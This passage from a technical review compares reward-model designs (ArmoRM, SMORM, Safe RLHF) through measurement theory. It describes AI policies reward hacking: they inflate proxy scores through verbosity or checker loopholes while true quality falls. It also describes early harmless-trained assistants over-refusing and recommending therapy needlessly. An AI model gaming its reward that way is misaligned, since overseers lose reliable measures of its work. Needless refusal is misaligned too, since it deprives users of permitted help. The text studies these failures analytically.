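| Household chemicals | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 | 0.15 + 0.63 = 0.78 |

A wins under the first set of weights and B under the second, although the ratings are the same. The order changes when helpfulness has a weight of two thirds, because A's lead of 0.3 in helpfulness then offsets its deficit of 0.6 in safety.

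The gate computes the weights from the prompt alone, so they stay the same even if the response is unexpectedly unsafe. If a request for a birthday poem gives safety a weight of 0.02, changing the poem from completely safe to completely unsafe lowers its total score by only 0.02 points through that attribute. More generally, a weighted sum lets enough helpfulness make up for a safety failure, which some non-additive rules prevent. An attribute's effect on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much the responses differ on it.

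### How preferences set the weights

Once the gate has set the weights, the score is a composite by construction. But nobody chose the weights. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million pairs of responses from ten datasets, using the Bradley–Terry model with an extra scaling factor β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(R_A − R_B))

The factor β is needed because the scores are close together. A gap of 0.05 implies a 51% chance of choosing A if β is 1, but a 99% chance if β is 100, its value at the start of training.

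The two responses from the table show how preferences determine the weights. Suppose β is 10 and the gate has to fit annotators' choices between A and B for one kind of prompt. If 90% choose A, the gap R_A − R_B must be (log 9)/10, or about 0.22, which requires a weight of 0.91 on helpfulness. If 90% choose B, the weight must be 0.42. The ratings are the same in both cases, so what the composite rewards depends only on the choices. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT annotators different priorities for training and for the final evaluation. Gates fitted to the two sets of judgments could have learned different weights for the same prompts.

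About 340,000 of the pairs, a third of the total, come from UltraFeedback and do not record anyone's choice between two responses. Wang and colleagues explain that these pairs come from comparing either GPT-4's overall scores or the averages of its other four ratings. If they came from the averages, and ArmoRM predicted the ratings perfectly, a weight of 0.25 on each of the four attributes would reproduce every label (leaving aside the length correction). The gate would then have learned a formula the dataset's creators chose, rather than how anyone weighs honesty against helpfulness.

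### Interpretational confounding

Interpretational confounding occurs when an unobserved variable ends up with a different meaning from the one its designer gave it. In *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) argued that this risk is particularly relevant to formative variables, and advised researchers to prefer reflective measures whenever possible. The problem arises because a formative variable with an error term cannot be estimated without an outcome. In *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, Edwards (2011) quotes David Heise's 1972 warning that such a variable is the composite that best predicts the outcome in a particular analysis. With a different outcome, the same indicators can produce a different composite under the same name.

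Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, used data on 331 films, for example, to form a variable called "personnel attractiveness" from the drawing power of a film's stars, director and producer. When the outcome was the number of cinema screens in the first two weeks, the stars had a weight of 0.20 and the director 0.12, while the producer's weight was not statistically significant. When the outcomes were reviews and viewers' ratings, only the director mattered. All three mattered for box-office takings, and the director had the largest weight, at 0.20. A single model of all eight outcomes fitted very badly, but each of the separate models fitted its own outcomes well, so a researcher who ran only one of them would not have seen that the weights changed with the outcome.

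Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the fault lies in the wrong model, not in formative indicators. If one variable carries the effects of all the indicators, their weights should stay the same whichever outcome the researcher uses, apart from sampling error and a change of scale. Franke and colleagues express this as a proportionality constraint. For example, if correctness affects annotators' choices twice as much as clarity does, and both work only through overall quality, then correctness must also have twice the effect of clarity on everything else that quality influences. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*, accepted that a wrong model could be involved but argued that researchers typically cannot detect it in practice.

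Bollen and Bauldry think the critics were describing composites, while Bollen was describing causal indicators. In ArmoRM's case, the outcomes are the preference datasets. Some concern harmless conversation, others computer code or the steps of a mathematical argument. A single quality is unlikely to explain the choices in all of them, so both Bollen and his critics have reason to expect unstable weights here.

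Developers could check this by training a separate gate on each dataset and comparing the weights that the gates give to the same prompts. Wang and colleagues trained one gate on all ten datasets together, which blends any differences. Weight can shift between near-duplicates, such as the two helpfulness ratings, with hardly any effect on the score, so developers should add those weights together before comparing gates. Agreement would also mean little if the datasets were too similar, because, as Franke and colleagues point out, outcomes that are alternative measures of the same thing satisfy proportionality automatically. Two datasets labeled by GPT-4 might agree for this reason. Comparing a dataset of crowdworkers' choices with one of experts' fact-checks would be a harder test.

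### The dispute over formative measurement

Edwards wants researchers to abandon formative measurement. He compares a formative variable to a survey question that asks for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and cooperation. Nobody can tell which of the three a high rating refers to, and adding up three separate answers creates the same ambiguity. He also objects that formative models treat their indicators as free of error, although the income someone reports may differ from what they earned. And if a variable consists of its indicators, they cannot cause it, because a cause and its effect must be distinct.

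His alternative keeps part of the formative structure. Each facet, such as satisfaction with pay or with colleagues, becomes a latent variable with its own reflective indicators. The facets cause an overall variable, which researchers measure directly with statements like "In general, I am satisfied with my job". If the overall variable is only a label for the combined facets, he recommends dropping it and studying the facets. ArmoRM has some of the data such a model needs, since two kinds of raters judged helpfulness. A developer who trains a policy cannot easily drop the overall score, because the usual algorithms need a single number.

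Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, answer seven common criticisms, including most of Edwards's. They argue that critics often confuse causal indicators with composites, and treat problems shared by all indicators as specific to formative ones. The objection about causes does not apply to ArmoRM's score, because the score is a composite and summarizes its parts, which need not cause it. The objection about ambiguity is stronger, although ArmoRM reduces the ambiguity by reporting the ratings and weights along with the score. Someone who inspects a response can see, for example, that it scored well for safety and badly for correctness, but the policy is trained only on the total.

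Errors in the ratings matter more when preferences determine the weights. Suppose annotators care equally about correctness and honesty, and the two are uncorrelated, but 90% of the variance in the predicted correctness ratings is real and only 50% of the variance in the predicted honesty ratings is. In an ordinary regression, the error multiplies each attribute's weight by its reliability, 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for honesty. After rescaling to add up to 1, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36 instead of 0.5 each. A low weight on honesty could therefore mean that people care little about it or that the model predicts it badly.

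With stipulated weights, the developer sets both to 0.5. The error still makes the score less accurate but does not change the intended balance. There is no outcome to choose, so interpretational confounding cannot occur, as Rhemtulla and colleagues note for composites with fixed weights. They add that nobody would say the indicators measure such a composite.

| Objection | Weights fitted to preferences | Weights stipulated in advance |
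|---|---|---|
| The choice of outcome changes the variable's meaning | Applies | Lapses |
| Errors in the ratings distort the weights | Applies | Lapses, but the score still contains the errors |
| One number hides which attribute changed | Applies | Applies |
| A part cannot cause the whole | Lapses for a composite | Lapses for a composite |

Bollen and Diamantopoulos reject the criticism that researchers should always set the coefficients in advance. They are right about causal indicators, because a causal effect is an empirical fact and a researcher who sets it in advance may get it wrong. The weights in a reward score can have a different purpose. How much helpfulness a company should give up for safety depends partly on what its product ought to do, and annotators' choices cannot settle that question. If the developer instead wants to predict those choices, fitting the weights to them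 is the obvious method, and the weights' dependence on preferences is deliberate.

Rhemtulla and colleagues argue that once enough effects are available to identify a latent variable, its causes add nothing to the measurement. This is a further difficulty for treating ArmoRM's score as a measure of latent quality. If annotators' choices reflect a common quality, those choices measure it. The 19 attributes, as its causes, would add nothing to that measurement, though they can still help explain the quality and predict it for new responses.

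### Comparing scores across prompts

When the weights change with the prompt, the score may not measure the same thing each time. Bollen and Bauldry allow the effect of a causal indicator to differ between groups, such as men and women, and suggest testing for this with an interaction term. The gate in effect adds many interactions between the prompt and the attributes. A defender of ArmoRM could therefore argue that the score always measures how well a response serves its prompt, and that only the attributes that contribute most to this vary, such as brevity for a summary or completeness for a proof.

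This definition is coherent, but the gate, like an ordinary reward model, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so the training data support the definition only for comparisons within a prompt.

ArmoRM's scores are still better anchored than those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, where adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Its ratings come from scales with fixed endpoints, and its weights must add up to 1. Without the length correction, a response rated 0.6 on every attribute would score 0.6 whatever the weights were.

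However, the weights can bring back an offset between prompts. A response with 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety scores 0.59 with the algebra weights and 0.82 with the chemicals weights. If nearly all responses are safe, nearly all responses to the chemicals prompt get a similar boost. The boost cancels within each pair, so training does not correct it. A developer who kept every response above 0.7 for further training would end up with many answers about chemicals and few about algebra, even though the answers about chemicals were no better.

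### Attributes read from a single-score model

Substituting the formula for the ratings into the one for the score gives

R(x, y) = v(x) · f(x, y), where v(x) = Σ gᵢ(x)(wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbosity)

An ordinary reward model has the same form with a fixed v. ArmoRM's 19 attributes are therefore directions in a feature space that the backbone first learned to produce one score. If the backbone had kept only the information needed for that score, every predicted rating would depend on that one number. Before the length correction, any ratings that rose with this number would rank responses identically, so shifting weight between them could not change the order.

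Real backbones keep more than this, but they may represent some attributes poorly if those attributes had little influence on the original choices. The linear layer can only use the information the backbone represents. A strong correlation between two predicted ratings is therefore weak evidence that one quality causes both, since the correlation may come from the backbone. This resembles a halo effect, but it arises in the model rather than in a rater's impression.

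*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the internal workings of ArmoRM with those of Skywork-Reward, a single-score model of the same size. Nadaf estimated a direction in each model for each of four attributes (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) and measured the cosines between them, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so some of ArmoRM's attributes nearly coincide while others are fairly distinct.

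Nadaf also listed the ten internal components that contributed most to the score for each attribute. In Skywork the lists were almost the same, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. This is consistent with ArmoRM combining partly separate attributes. But the two models also had different training data, so a better comparison would be with the reward model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen backbone. Because ArmoRM has no single reward direction, Nadaf used the average of its 19 directions, which ignores the gate. A component's contribution also predicted its causal importance poorly. When he swapped in activity from the other response, the changes in ArmoRM's score were almost unrelated to the contributions (average rank correlation −0.03), though he tested only one pair of responses per attribute.

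An attribute's name may not describe what the model has learned to predict. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post on the forum LessWrong about ArmoRM's 19 outputs, concludes that a label alone does not show whether an output can be audited. This also matters for the weights, because a high weight on "honesty" does little to favor honest responses if the rating mostly tracks a confident tone.

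### RewardBench results

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored 89.3.

| Category | ArmoRM | Bradley–Terry model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 | +10.9 |
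| Prior sets, at half weight | 74.3 | 74.9 | −0.6 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from Chat Hard and Reasoning. The backbone did not change, so its features must already have contained information that the original score did not use. ArmoRM adds attribute ratings, a length correction, a gate and new preference data, but Wang and colleagues report no results with only some of these, so it is less clear which addition used that information. The new data include 80,000 pairs from a project on checking mathematical reasoning, which may have helped with Reasoning. The length correction may also have helped, since the better response on RewardBench is more often the shorter one.

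Testing two more versions would separate these influences. The first would use the same ratings with fixed weights. The second would drop the attributes and fit a single new score directly to the million pairs, using the same frozen backbone. If the second did as well as ArmoRM, the attributes would make the score easier to inspect but not more accurate.

Even a clean result on RewardBench would not favor either reading of the score, because an accurate estimate of a latent quality and a composite with well-chosen weights would both do well. The benchmark also does not compare scores across prompts, where changing weights cause the most trouble.

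Other systems soon overtook ArmoRM. It averages 90.8% on RewardBench's four main categories, against 94.1% for NVIDIA's best single-score model. The benchmark's 2025 successor, RewardBench 2, is harder and usually requires a reward model to pick the best of four responses instead of two.

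## SMORM: one overall score and several attribute scores trained together

ArmoRM's developers froze the backbone before fitting the attribute ratings, so its attribute scores could use only what the backbone had already learned. SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model) instead trains the backbone on preference choices and attribute ratings at the same time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed it mainly to reduce reward hacking (*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, 2025). They suspected that reward models trained only on preference choices miss finer differences in quality, especially on unfamiliar prompts.

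### Two kinds of output from one backbone

As in ArmoRM, the outputs are weighted sums of the backbone's features f(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. One set of coefficients gives an overall score, and K further sets give K attribute scores:

r_s = w_s · f(x, y)

rᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y)

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs, which depends on r_s. The second is the squared difference between each rᵢ and the rating a person or language model gave. The pairs and the rated responses may come from different datasets. With the HelpSteer2 ratings, K is 5.

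Developers can then obtain a reward score in three ways.

| Version | Reward score |
|---|---|
| SMORM-F | The overall score r_s |
| SMORM-L | The mean of the attribute scores, r_m |
| SMORM-M | The average of r_s and r_m |

SMORM-L is a composite with equal weights, so verbosity counts as much in a response's favor as correctness. NVIDIA's search for the best weights on the same data gave verbosity a negative weight. SMORM-M adds r_m and r_s, which have different units because the rating scale sets the unit of r_m and the noise in people's choices sets the unit of r_s. If the standard deviation across responses were 3 for r_s and 0.5 for r_m, SMORM-M would rank responses almost exactly as SMORM-F does.

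### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem links the two kinds of output:

r_m(x, y) ≥ c · r_s(x, y) − ε

The attribute average cannot fall below c times the overall score, minus ε. The SMORM paper concludes that a policy trained on r_s alone should also achieve reasonable attribute scores.

The paper defines c with matrices, but substituting the proof's solutions for the coefficients simplifies c to the average lead of preferred over rejected responses in r_m, divided by their average lead in r_s. Suppose preferred responses lead by 0.5 in helpfulness, 0.5 in correctness, 0.2 in coherence and 0.1 in complexity, and trail by 0.3 in verbosity. Their average lead in r_m is 0.2. If their average lead in r_s is 0.5, c is 0.4.

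The theorem assumes that these attribute leads do not add up to a negative number. In this sense, attributes and preference must correlate positively overall, though a single attribute may go the other way, as verbosity does here. Zhang and colleagues find the assumption natural because annotators usually choose responses with higher ratings. If the leads cancel out, c is zero and a high overall score guarantees nothing. Even with a large c, the bound applies only to the average, which a response can raise by being wordy and sophisticated while getting its facts wrong.

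The other constant, ε, accounts for whatever is in the attribute scores but not in the overall score. The table shows what the theorem guarantees for a response with r_s = 2, if both r_s and r_m are measured relative to their averages.

| c | ε | Lowest possible r_m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 above average |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.22 below average |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2.2 below average |

On a scale from 0 to 4, few responses are 2.2 points below average, so the last guarantee excludes almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues report no measured values of c or ε, but their proof gives a reason to expect a large ε:

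ε = B‖E‖ / √λ

B is the maximum length of a feature vector, and ‖E‖ is the size of the part of the attribute scores that is unrelated to r_s. λ is the smallest mean squared difference, in any direction, between the features of preferred and rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues note that backbones have more dimensions than the data need. The features then hardly differ in some directions, so λ is close to zero. A λ of 0.0001 multiplies ε by 100.

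‖E‖ is zero only if every attribute score is a multiple of r_s, which would hold if the attributes were error-free reflective indicators of one quality. The bound is tightest when the attribute scores are redundant and weakens as they add more to the overall score.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that if response A has a higher r_s than response B, it has a higher lower bound on r_m. But B can still have the higher r_m. The proof implies an upper bound of c · r_s + ε on r_m, so A is certain to have the higher r_m only if its r_s exceeds B's by more than 2ε/c, which is 1.5 with the values in the first row.

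### What joint training adds

The proof takes the features as given and doesn't depend on joint training, so the inequality would also hold for attribute scores fitted to a frozen backbone. The value of c depends on how the ratings relate to the features, and the two can be related even if no attribute output has been trained. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' argument that c would be zero without attribute training. Any benefit of joint training must therefore come from better features.

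Their second theorem treats the ratings as extra information about the backbone's parameters, which reduces the error of both outputs when there is enough data. The argument assumes that the same parameters are right for both tasks. If the choices favor one representation and the ratings another, joint training could make either output worse. In their tests, this happened only when the ratings had an extreme weight. SMORM-F fell slightly below an ordinary reward model when the ratings had ten times their normal weight, and SMORM-L fell slightly below an ordinary attribute model when they had a hundredth of their normal weight.

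At normal weights, both outputs improved. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 40,000 pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, RewardBench accuracy rose from 68.5% to 77.8% for the overall score and from 66.0% to 79.9% for the attribute average. However, SMORM was trained on more data than either of the models it outperformed. In a smaller test where the overall and attribute labels covered the same UltraFeedback responses, the overall score still improved, from 52.9% to 56.4%.

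### The reward-hacking experiments

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues started the policy and all the reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google with two billion parameters. The reward models learned from 80,000 pairs of responses. SMORM also used HelpSteer2 ratings, but only of responses in those pairs, so it had extra labels but no extra text. The policy then generated responses to prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback.

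The researchers optimized against each reward model with PPO and with best-of-n selection. They ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the response with the highest reward score is selected. They raised n from 1 to 405. They used a "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, as the standard of true quality. They count it as reward hacking if the score being optimized rises while the gold score falls.

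The comparison included an ordinary Bradley–Terry model; GRM, which keeps training the reward model to generate text; and ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length.

| Reward model | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Rises | Falls as n grows |
| ODIN | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Separate overall and attribute models, combined | Rises steadily | Lower than with the ordinary model |
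| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Highest | Highest |

The third row supports joint training in particular, because that system also used both kinds of label. Zhang and colleagues say its weak attribute model lowered the quality of the combined score. SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M, which they take as support for Theorem 1, but this could also happen if r_s dominates the average in SMORM-M.

With reward models built on Mistral-7B instead, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still scored higher. The failures in the table may therefore be largely due to the small size of the reward models used there.

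The gold model is itself a learned reward model, so a style that both it and SMORM score highly would count as an improvement. GPT-4o separately compared the policies' responses to 500 prompts. The policy trained with SMORM-F won 75.7% of comparisons against the one trained with the ordinary model and 69.5% against the one trained with GRM. GPT-4o's instructions mentioned level of detail twice among the things to consider, which may have favored longer answers.

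### Reward hacking on the reflective reading

On the reflective reading, reward hacking occurs when the policy raises an indicator xᵢ without raising the latent variable η. In the equation xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, it increases the error εᵢ. Similarly, a thermometer held over a candle shows a higher temperature although the room is no warmer.

Random error alone would not make quality fall. If quality and error were independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 405 responses would score about 4.2 above average, and half of that, 2.1, would be real quality. A gold score that falls as n grows suggests that something that raises the score also lowers quality, as padding might.

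Formal definitions of reward hacking also compare the score with a separate true reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives Skalse and colleagues' definition, under which a reward is "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a more lenient definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a reward that correlates with the true one is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the starting policy. If the true reward rises by 1 during training and then falls to 0.5 above its starting point while the score keeps rising, the score is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but under Laidlaw and colleagues' it is hackable only if further optimization would take the true reward below its starting point.

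### Reward hacking on the formative reading

If the score is a composite, a policy that raises any positively weighted component raises the score, as the score's definition specifies. In Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, responses became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent as the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Suppose the first two attributes rose by 1 point each and the other three fell by 0.5. The composite would rise by 0.1 under SMORM-L's equal weights but fall by 0.8 under the weights of NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model.

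Under SMORM-F, all five attribute scores improved. But these scores came from SMORM's own outputs, which share a backbone with the reward that the policy was maximizing. A response that exploited the backbone could have scored well on all five.

A developer who calls the first policy's behavior hacking must have some other composite in mind. Let aᵢ be the true level of attribute i, âᵢ its measured level, wᵢ its weight in the score and vᵢ the weight it ought to have. The difference between the score and the intended composite is then

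Σ wᵢ(âᵢ − aᵢ) + Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)aᵢ − Σ vⱼaⱼ

where the last sum covers attributes that the score leaves out. The fault therefore lies in the measurement, the weights or the choice of components, and each needs a different repair. More accurate ratings do not help if the weights are wrong.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate some of these faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria, and used an AI model to check whether each response met each criterion. Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger AI judges whether the policy deserved credit for each criterion it had newly been credited with meeting. The table gives the weighted share of new credit that all three judges rejected.

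| Model that checked the criteria | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These are measurement faults, and a better checker removed most of them. In about a third of the cases, a criterion had several requirements and the checker marked it as met when only some of them were.

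A better checker did not solve the second problem. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy's responses, while judges who gave an overall verdict without rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained policy's responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The fault lies in which criteria the rubrics included or how much each one counted. The overall verdicts, which are reflective indicators, exposed this fault, but the composite could not reveal it because the responses had improved by the composite's definition.

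Adding conciseness to the rubrics might help, but it would also change what the score measures. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) makes the same point about formative indicators in general.

### Do single-score models already encode attributes?

SMORM's attribute training would matter less if ordinary reward models already represented correctness, verbosity and the other attributes. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MRMBench to test this in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on its final features to predict whether a response was labelled high or low on one attribute. The harmlessness labels came from a safety dataset, and the labels for the other five attributes came from the original HelpSteer.

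Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively but struggle to capture all dimensions at once. The first conclusion looks too strong when the scores are compared with those of a probe that always gives the same answer.

| Attribute | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, not trained as a reward model | Best reward model | Probable score of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
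| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 75.3% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 77.2% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.2% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

The third column omits UltraRM-13B, whose results appear to be in the wrong columns. The last column is inferred from one reward model, RM-Gemma-2B. A model with a different base has almost identical scores on all six attributes, which is unlikely unless both probes ignored the responses. RM-Gemma-2B's harmlessness score also falls from 54.5% to 45.5% in a harder version with three labels. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the probe always answered "harmful" in the first version and always "harmless" in the second.

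By this comparison, the evidence is strong for harmlessness, modest for helpfulness and correctness, and almost absent for the other three. Even for harmlessness, much of the information was there before preference training. The low scores do not prove that the features lack the other attributes, because accuracy is a poor measure when one label is much more common, and each probe had only about 100 training steps.

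Huo and colleagues appear to have tested the gold model that Zhang and colleagues used as the standard in their experiments. It scored 80.2% on harmlessness, but on the other five attributes it scored no higher than a constant answer would. The probes are therefore little evidence that it can judge whether a longer answer is also more correct.

A successful probe would not show that a model encodes attributes separately. Helpfulness and correctness are strongly correlated in HelpSteer, so both probes could rely on features that capture one general quality. A stricter test would check whether the correctness probe still works among responses with the same helpfulness label.

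A model's score also does not necessarily depend on everything its features encode. Huo and colleagues try to identify the attributes behind a score by measuring how close a response's features are to those of typical labeled responses. Closeness shows that the responses are similar, but not that changing the attribute would change the score. Measuring it may still help against reward hacking, because a reward model is less reliable on responses unlike its training data. When the researchers discarded distant responses during PPO, the policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

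### Why a shared backbone is not yet a MIMIC model

SMORM seems to fit a MIMIC model, with the ratings as causes, the choices as effects and the backbone between them. If ratings and choices both carry information about the same quality, learning to predict one should help predict the other, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Other structures would produce the same benefit. The ratings and choices could all be effects of a single quality, as in a purely reflective model, or of an annotator's general impression. Length alone could also produce it. If long responses get higher ratings and win more often, a backbone that represents length will improve both outputs.

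SMORM's structure also differs from that of a MIMIC model. The latent variable η in a MIMIC model is a single quantity, while SMORM's backbone outputs many features. SMORM computes the overall score r_s and the attribute scores directly from these features, so r_s does not depend on the attribute scores. For example, deleting the correctness output after training would not change r_s for any response.

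VanderWeele distinguishes a basic formative model, which consists only of the equation, from a structural one, which adds that all effects of the indicators run through η. A MIMIC model includes this structural assumption, and good predictions cannot establish that it is true. For example, annotators might choose a complex response because it seems to have taken more work, even if they think it is no better overall. Complexity would then affect their choices other than through quality, and SMORM could still predict both the ratings and the choices well.

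Editing responses would give a better test. Suppose correcting a date and improving the layout each raise a response's overall mark by half a point. If both edits affect choices only through quality, they should increase its chance of being chosen by the same amount. If the corrected version beats the original 60% of the time and the version with the better layout beats it 75% of the time, a single η cannot account for both results.

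## Helpfulness and harmlessness scored separately

None of HelpSteer2's other attributes correlates negatively with helpfulness, but harmlessness can, because instructions for making a bomb help the person who asks for them and endanger others. The best-known data on this conflict come from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which crowdworkers did two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked a language model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response. The core dataset contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

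### Evidence of a conflict

Reward models that learned from only one task did much worse than chance on the other. A model that has learned to reward full answers also rewards a full answer about robbing a bank, and a red-teamer would mark that answer as more harmful. Accuracy below 50% implies a negative correlation. If the differences between paired responses are jointly normal on the two attributes, then

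accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A helpfulness model that picks the less harmful response in 30% of pairs would therefore have scores that correlate with harmlessness at about −0.59.

When Bai and colleagues mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a single reward model could learn both, and larger models did better. Multiplying the loss on harmlessness by ten lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that the reward model may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard. Its score would then be a composite whose weights change with the prompt, as in ArmoRM, but with weights that nobody can read.

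The policies trained on such scores were less successful at first, and many recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores well on red-teaming prompts, whereas being helpful takes skill. The data also contained few excellent replies to harmful requests, such as explanations of why a request is harmful, because red-teamers always continued the conversation from the worse response. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The balance between the two goals thus depended on the mix of prompts as well as on the score.

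Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the comparison with 54 small reward models trained on the Anthropic data. The table gives the models' average accuracy on three helpfulness tests. In the third, the worse response looks helpful but isn't.

| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
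| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, "neighbor" | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

The researchers conclude that the two goals interfere with each other because the mixed models solved only 57% of the helpfulness items that at least one specialized model solved. But a mixed model loses credit on this measure for items that only the harmlessness model solved, as happens on LLMBar. On all three tests, the mixed models score almost the same as the helpfulness models, which is consistent with a score that applies one standard per prompt. The mixed models' scores lay closer to zero even when they ranked the responses correctly, which is clearer evidence of interference.

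### What a negative correlation rules out

One has to code both attributes so that higher is better before interpreting the correlation between them. Red-teamers chose the more harmful response, so their choices have to be reversed to measure harmlessness. If a single quality made responses both more helpful and less harmful, helpfulness would correlate negatively with harm and positively with harmlessness.

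If two reflective indicators have uncorrelated errors, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. A correlation of −0.6 between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore requires one negative loading, for example 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.75 for harmlessness. A latent variable with these loadings could exist, but "compliance with the request" would be a better name for it than "quality", and developers don't want to maximize it.

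Both attributes could also reflect a common quality as well as compliance. If quality has a loading of 0.5 on each attribute, and compliance has loadings of 0.7 and −0.7, their correlation is 0.25 − 0.49 = −0.24. A negative correlation is therefore evidence against quality being the only common cause, but it does not show that the attributes have no common cause.

A formative score allows any correlation between its attributes, but the choice of weights matters most when the attributes conflict. Suppose one developer weights standardized helpfulness and harmlessness at 0.7 and 0.3, and another does the reverse. If the attributes correlate at −0.6, the two composites correlate at only 0.22, and the developers will often disagree about which response is better.

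### The correlation depends on the sample

Red-teamers look for conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, so their conversations contain more of them than ordinary use does. Suppose the two attributes correlate at −0.6 on risky prompts and 0.3 on ordinary ones, with the same averages and spreads in both groups. The overall correlation is then −0.15 if half of the prompts are risky and 0.21 if a tenth are.

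The responses matter too. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives separate scores for pairs of responses to the same prompt.

| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US senator's home address | Gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
| The same | Refuses | −0.46 | 15.13 |
| Help with a phishing website | Refuses, offers legitimate help | 11.81 | 12.31 |
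| The same | Only refuses | −5.06 | 18.50 |

In the phishing example, both responses are safe, and the better one gains much more in helpfulness than it loses in harmlessness. The paper also describes two refusals with the same ending whose scores conflict only because of their phrasing. A negative correlation between scores can therefore come partly from quirks of the reward models.

Other datasets show little conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023), which judges the two separately, found no significant correlation between its helpfulness score and the label "safe". In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared medical answers and also rated them. The answer they chose was less harmless than the other in only 4.0% of 5,162 votes, although in another 42% the two were equally harmless. When the researchers divided the answers by length, preference scores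 correlated with harmlessness at 0.25 in one group and −0.14 in the other.

A developer should therefore measure the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness on responses like those the policy will produce, and measure it again as the policy changes. Once nearly every response is harmless, harmlessness scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, as happened with coherence scores in HelpSteer2.

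### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) kept helpfulness and harmlessness separate throughout training. Crowdworkers first labeled each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the safety comparisons. When the researchers asked for one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.7%, as one would expect if people weigh the attributes differently but largely agree on each. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, although a tenth of the safety model's training mix was helpfulness data.

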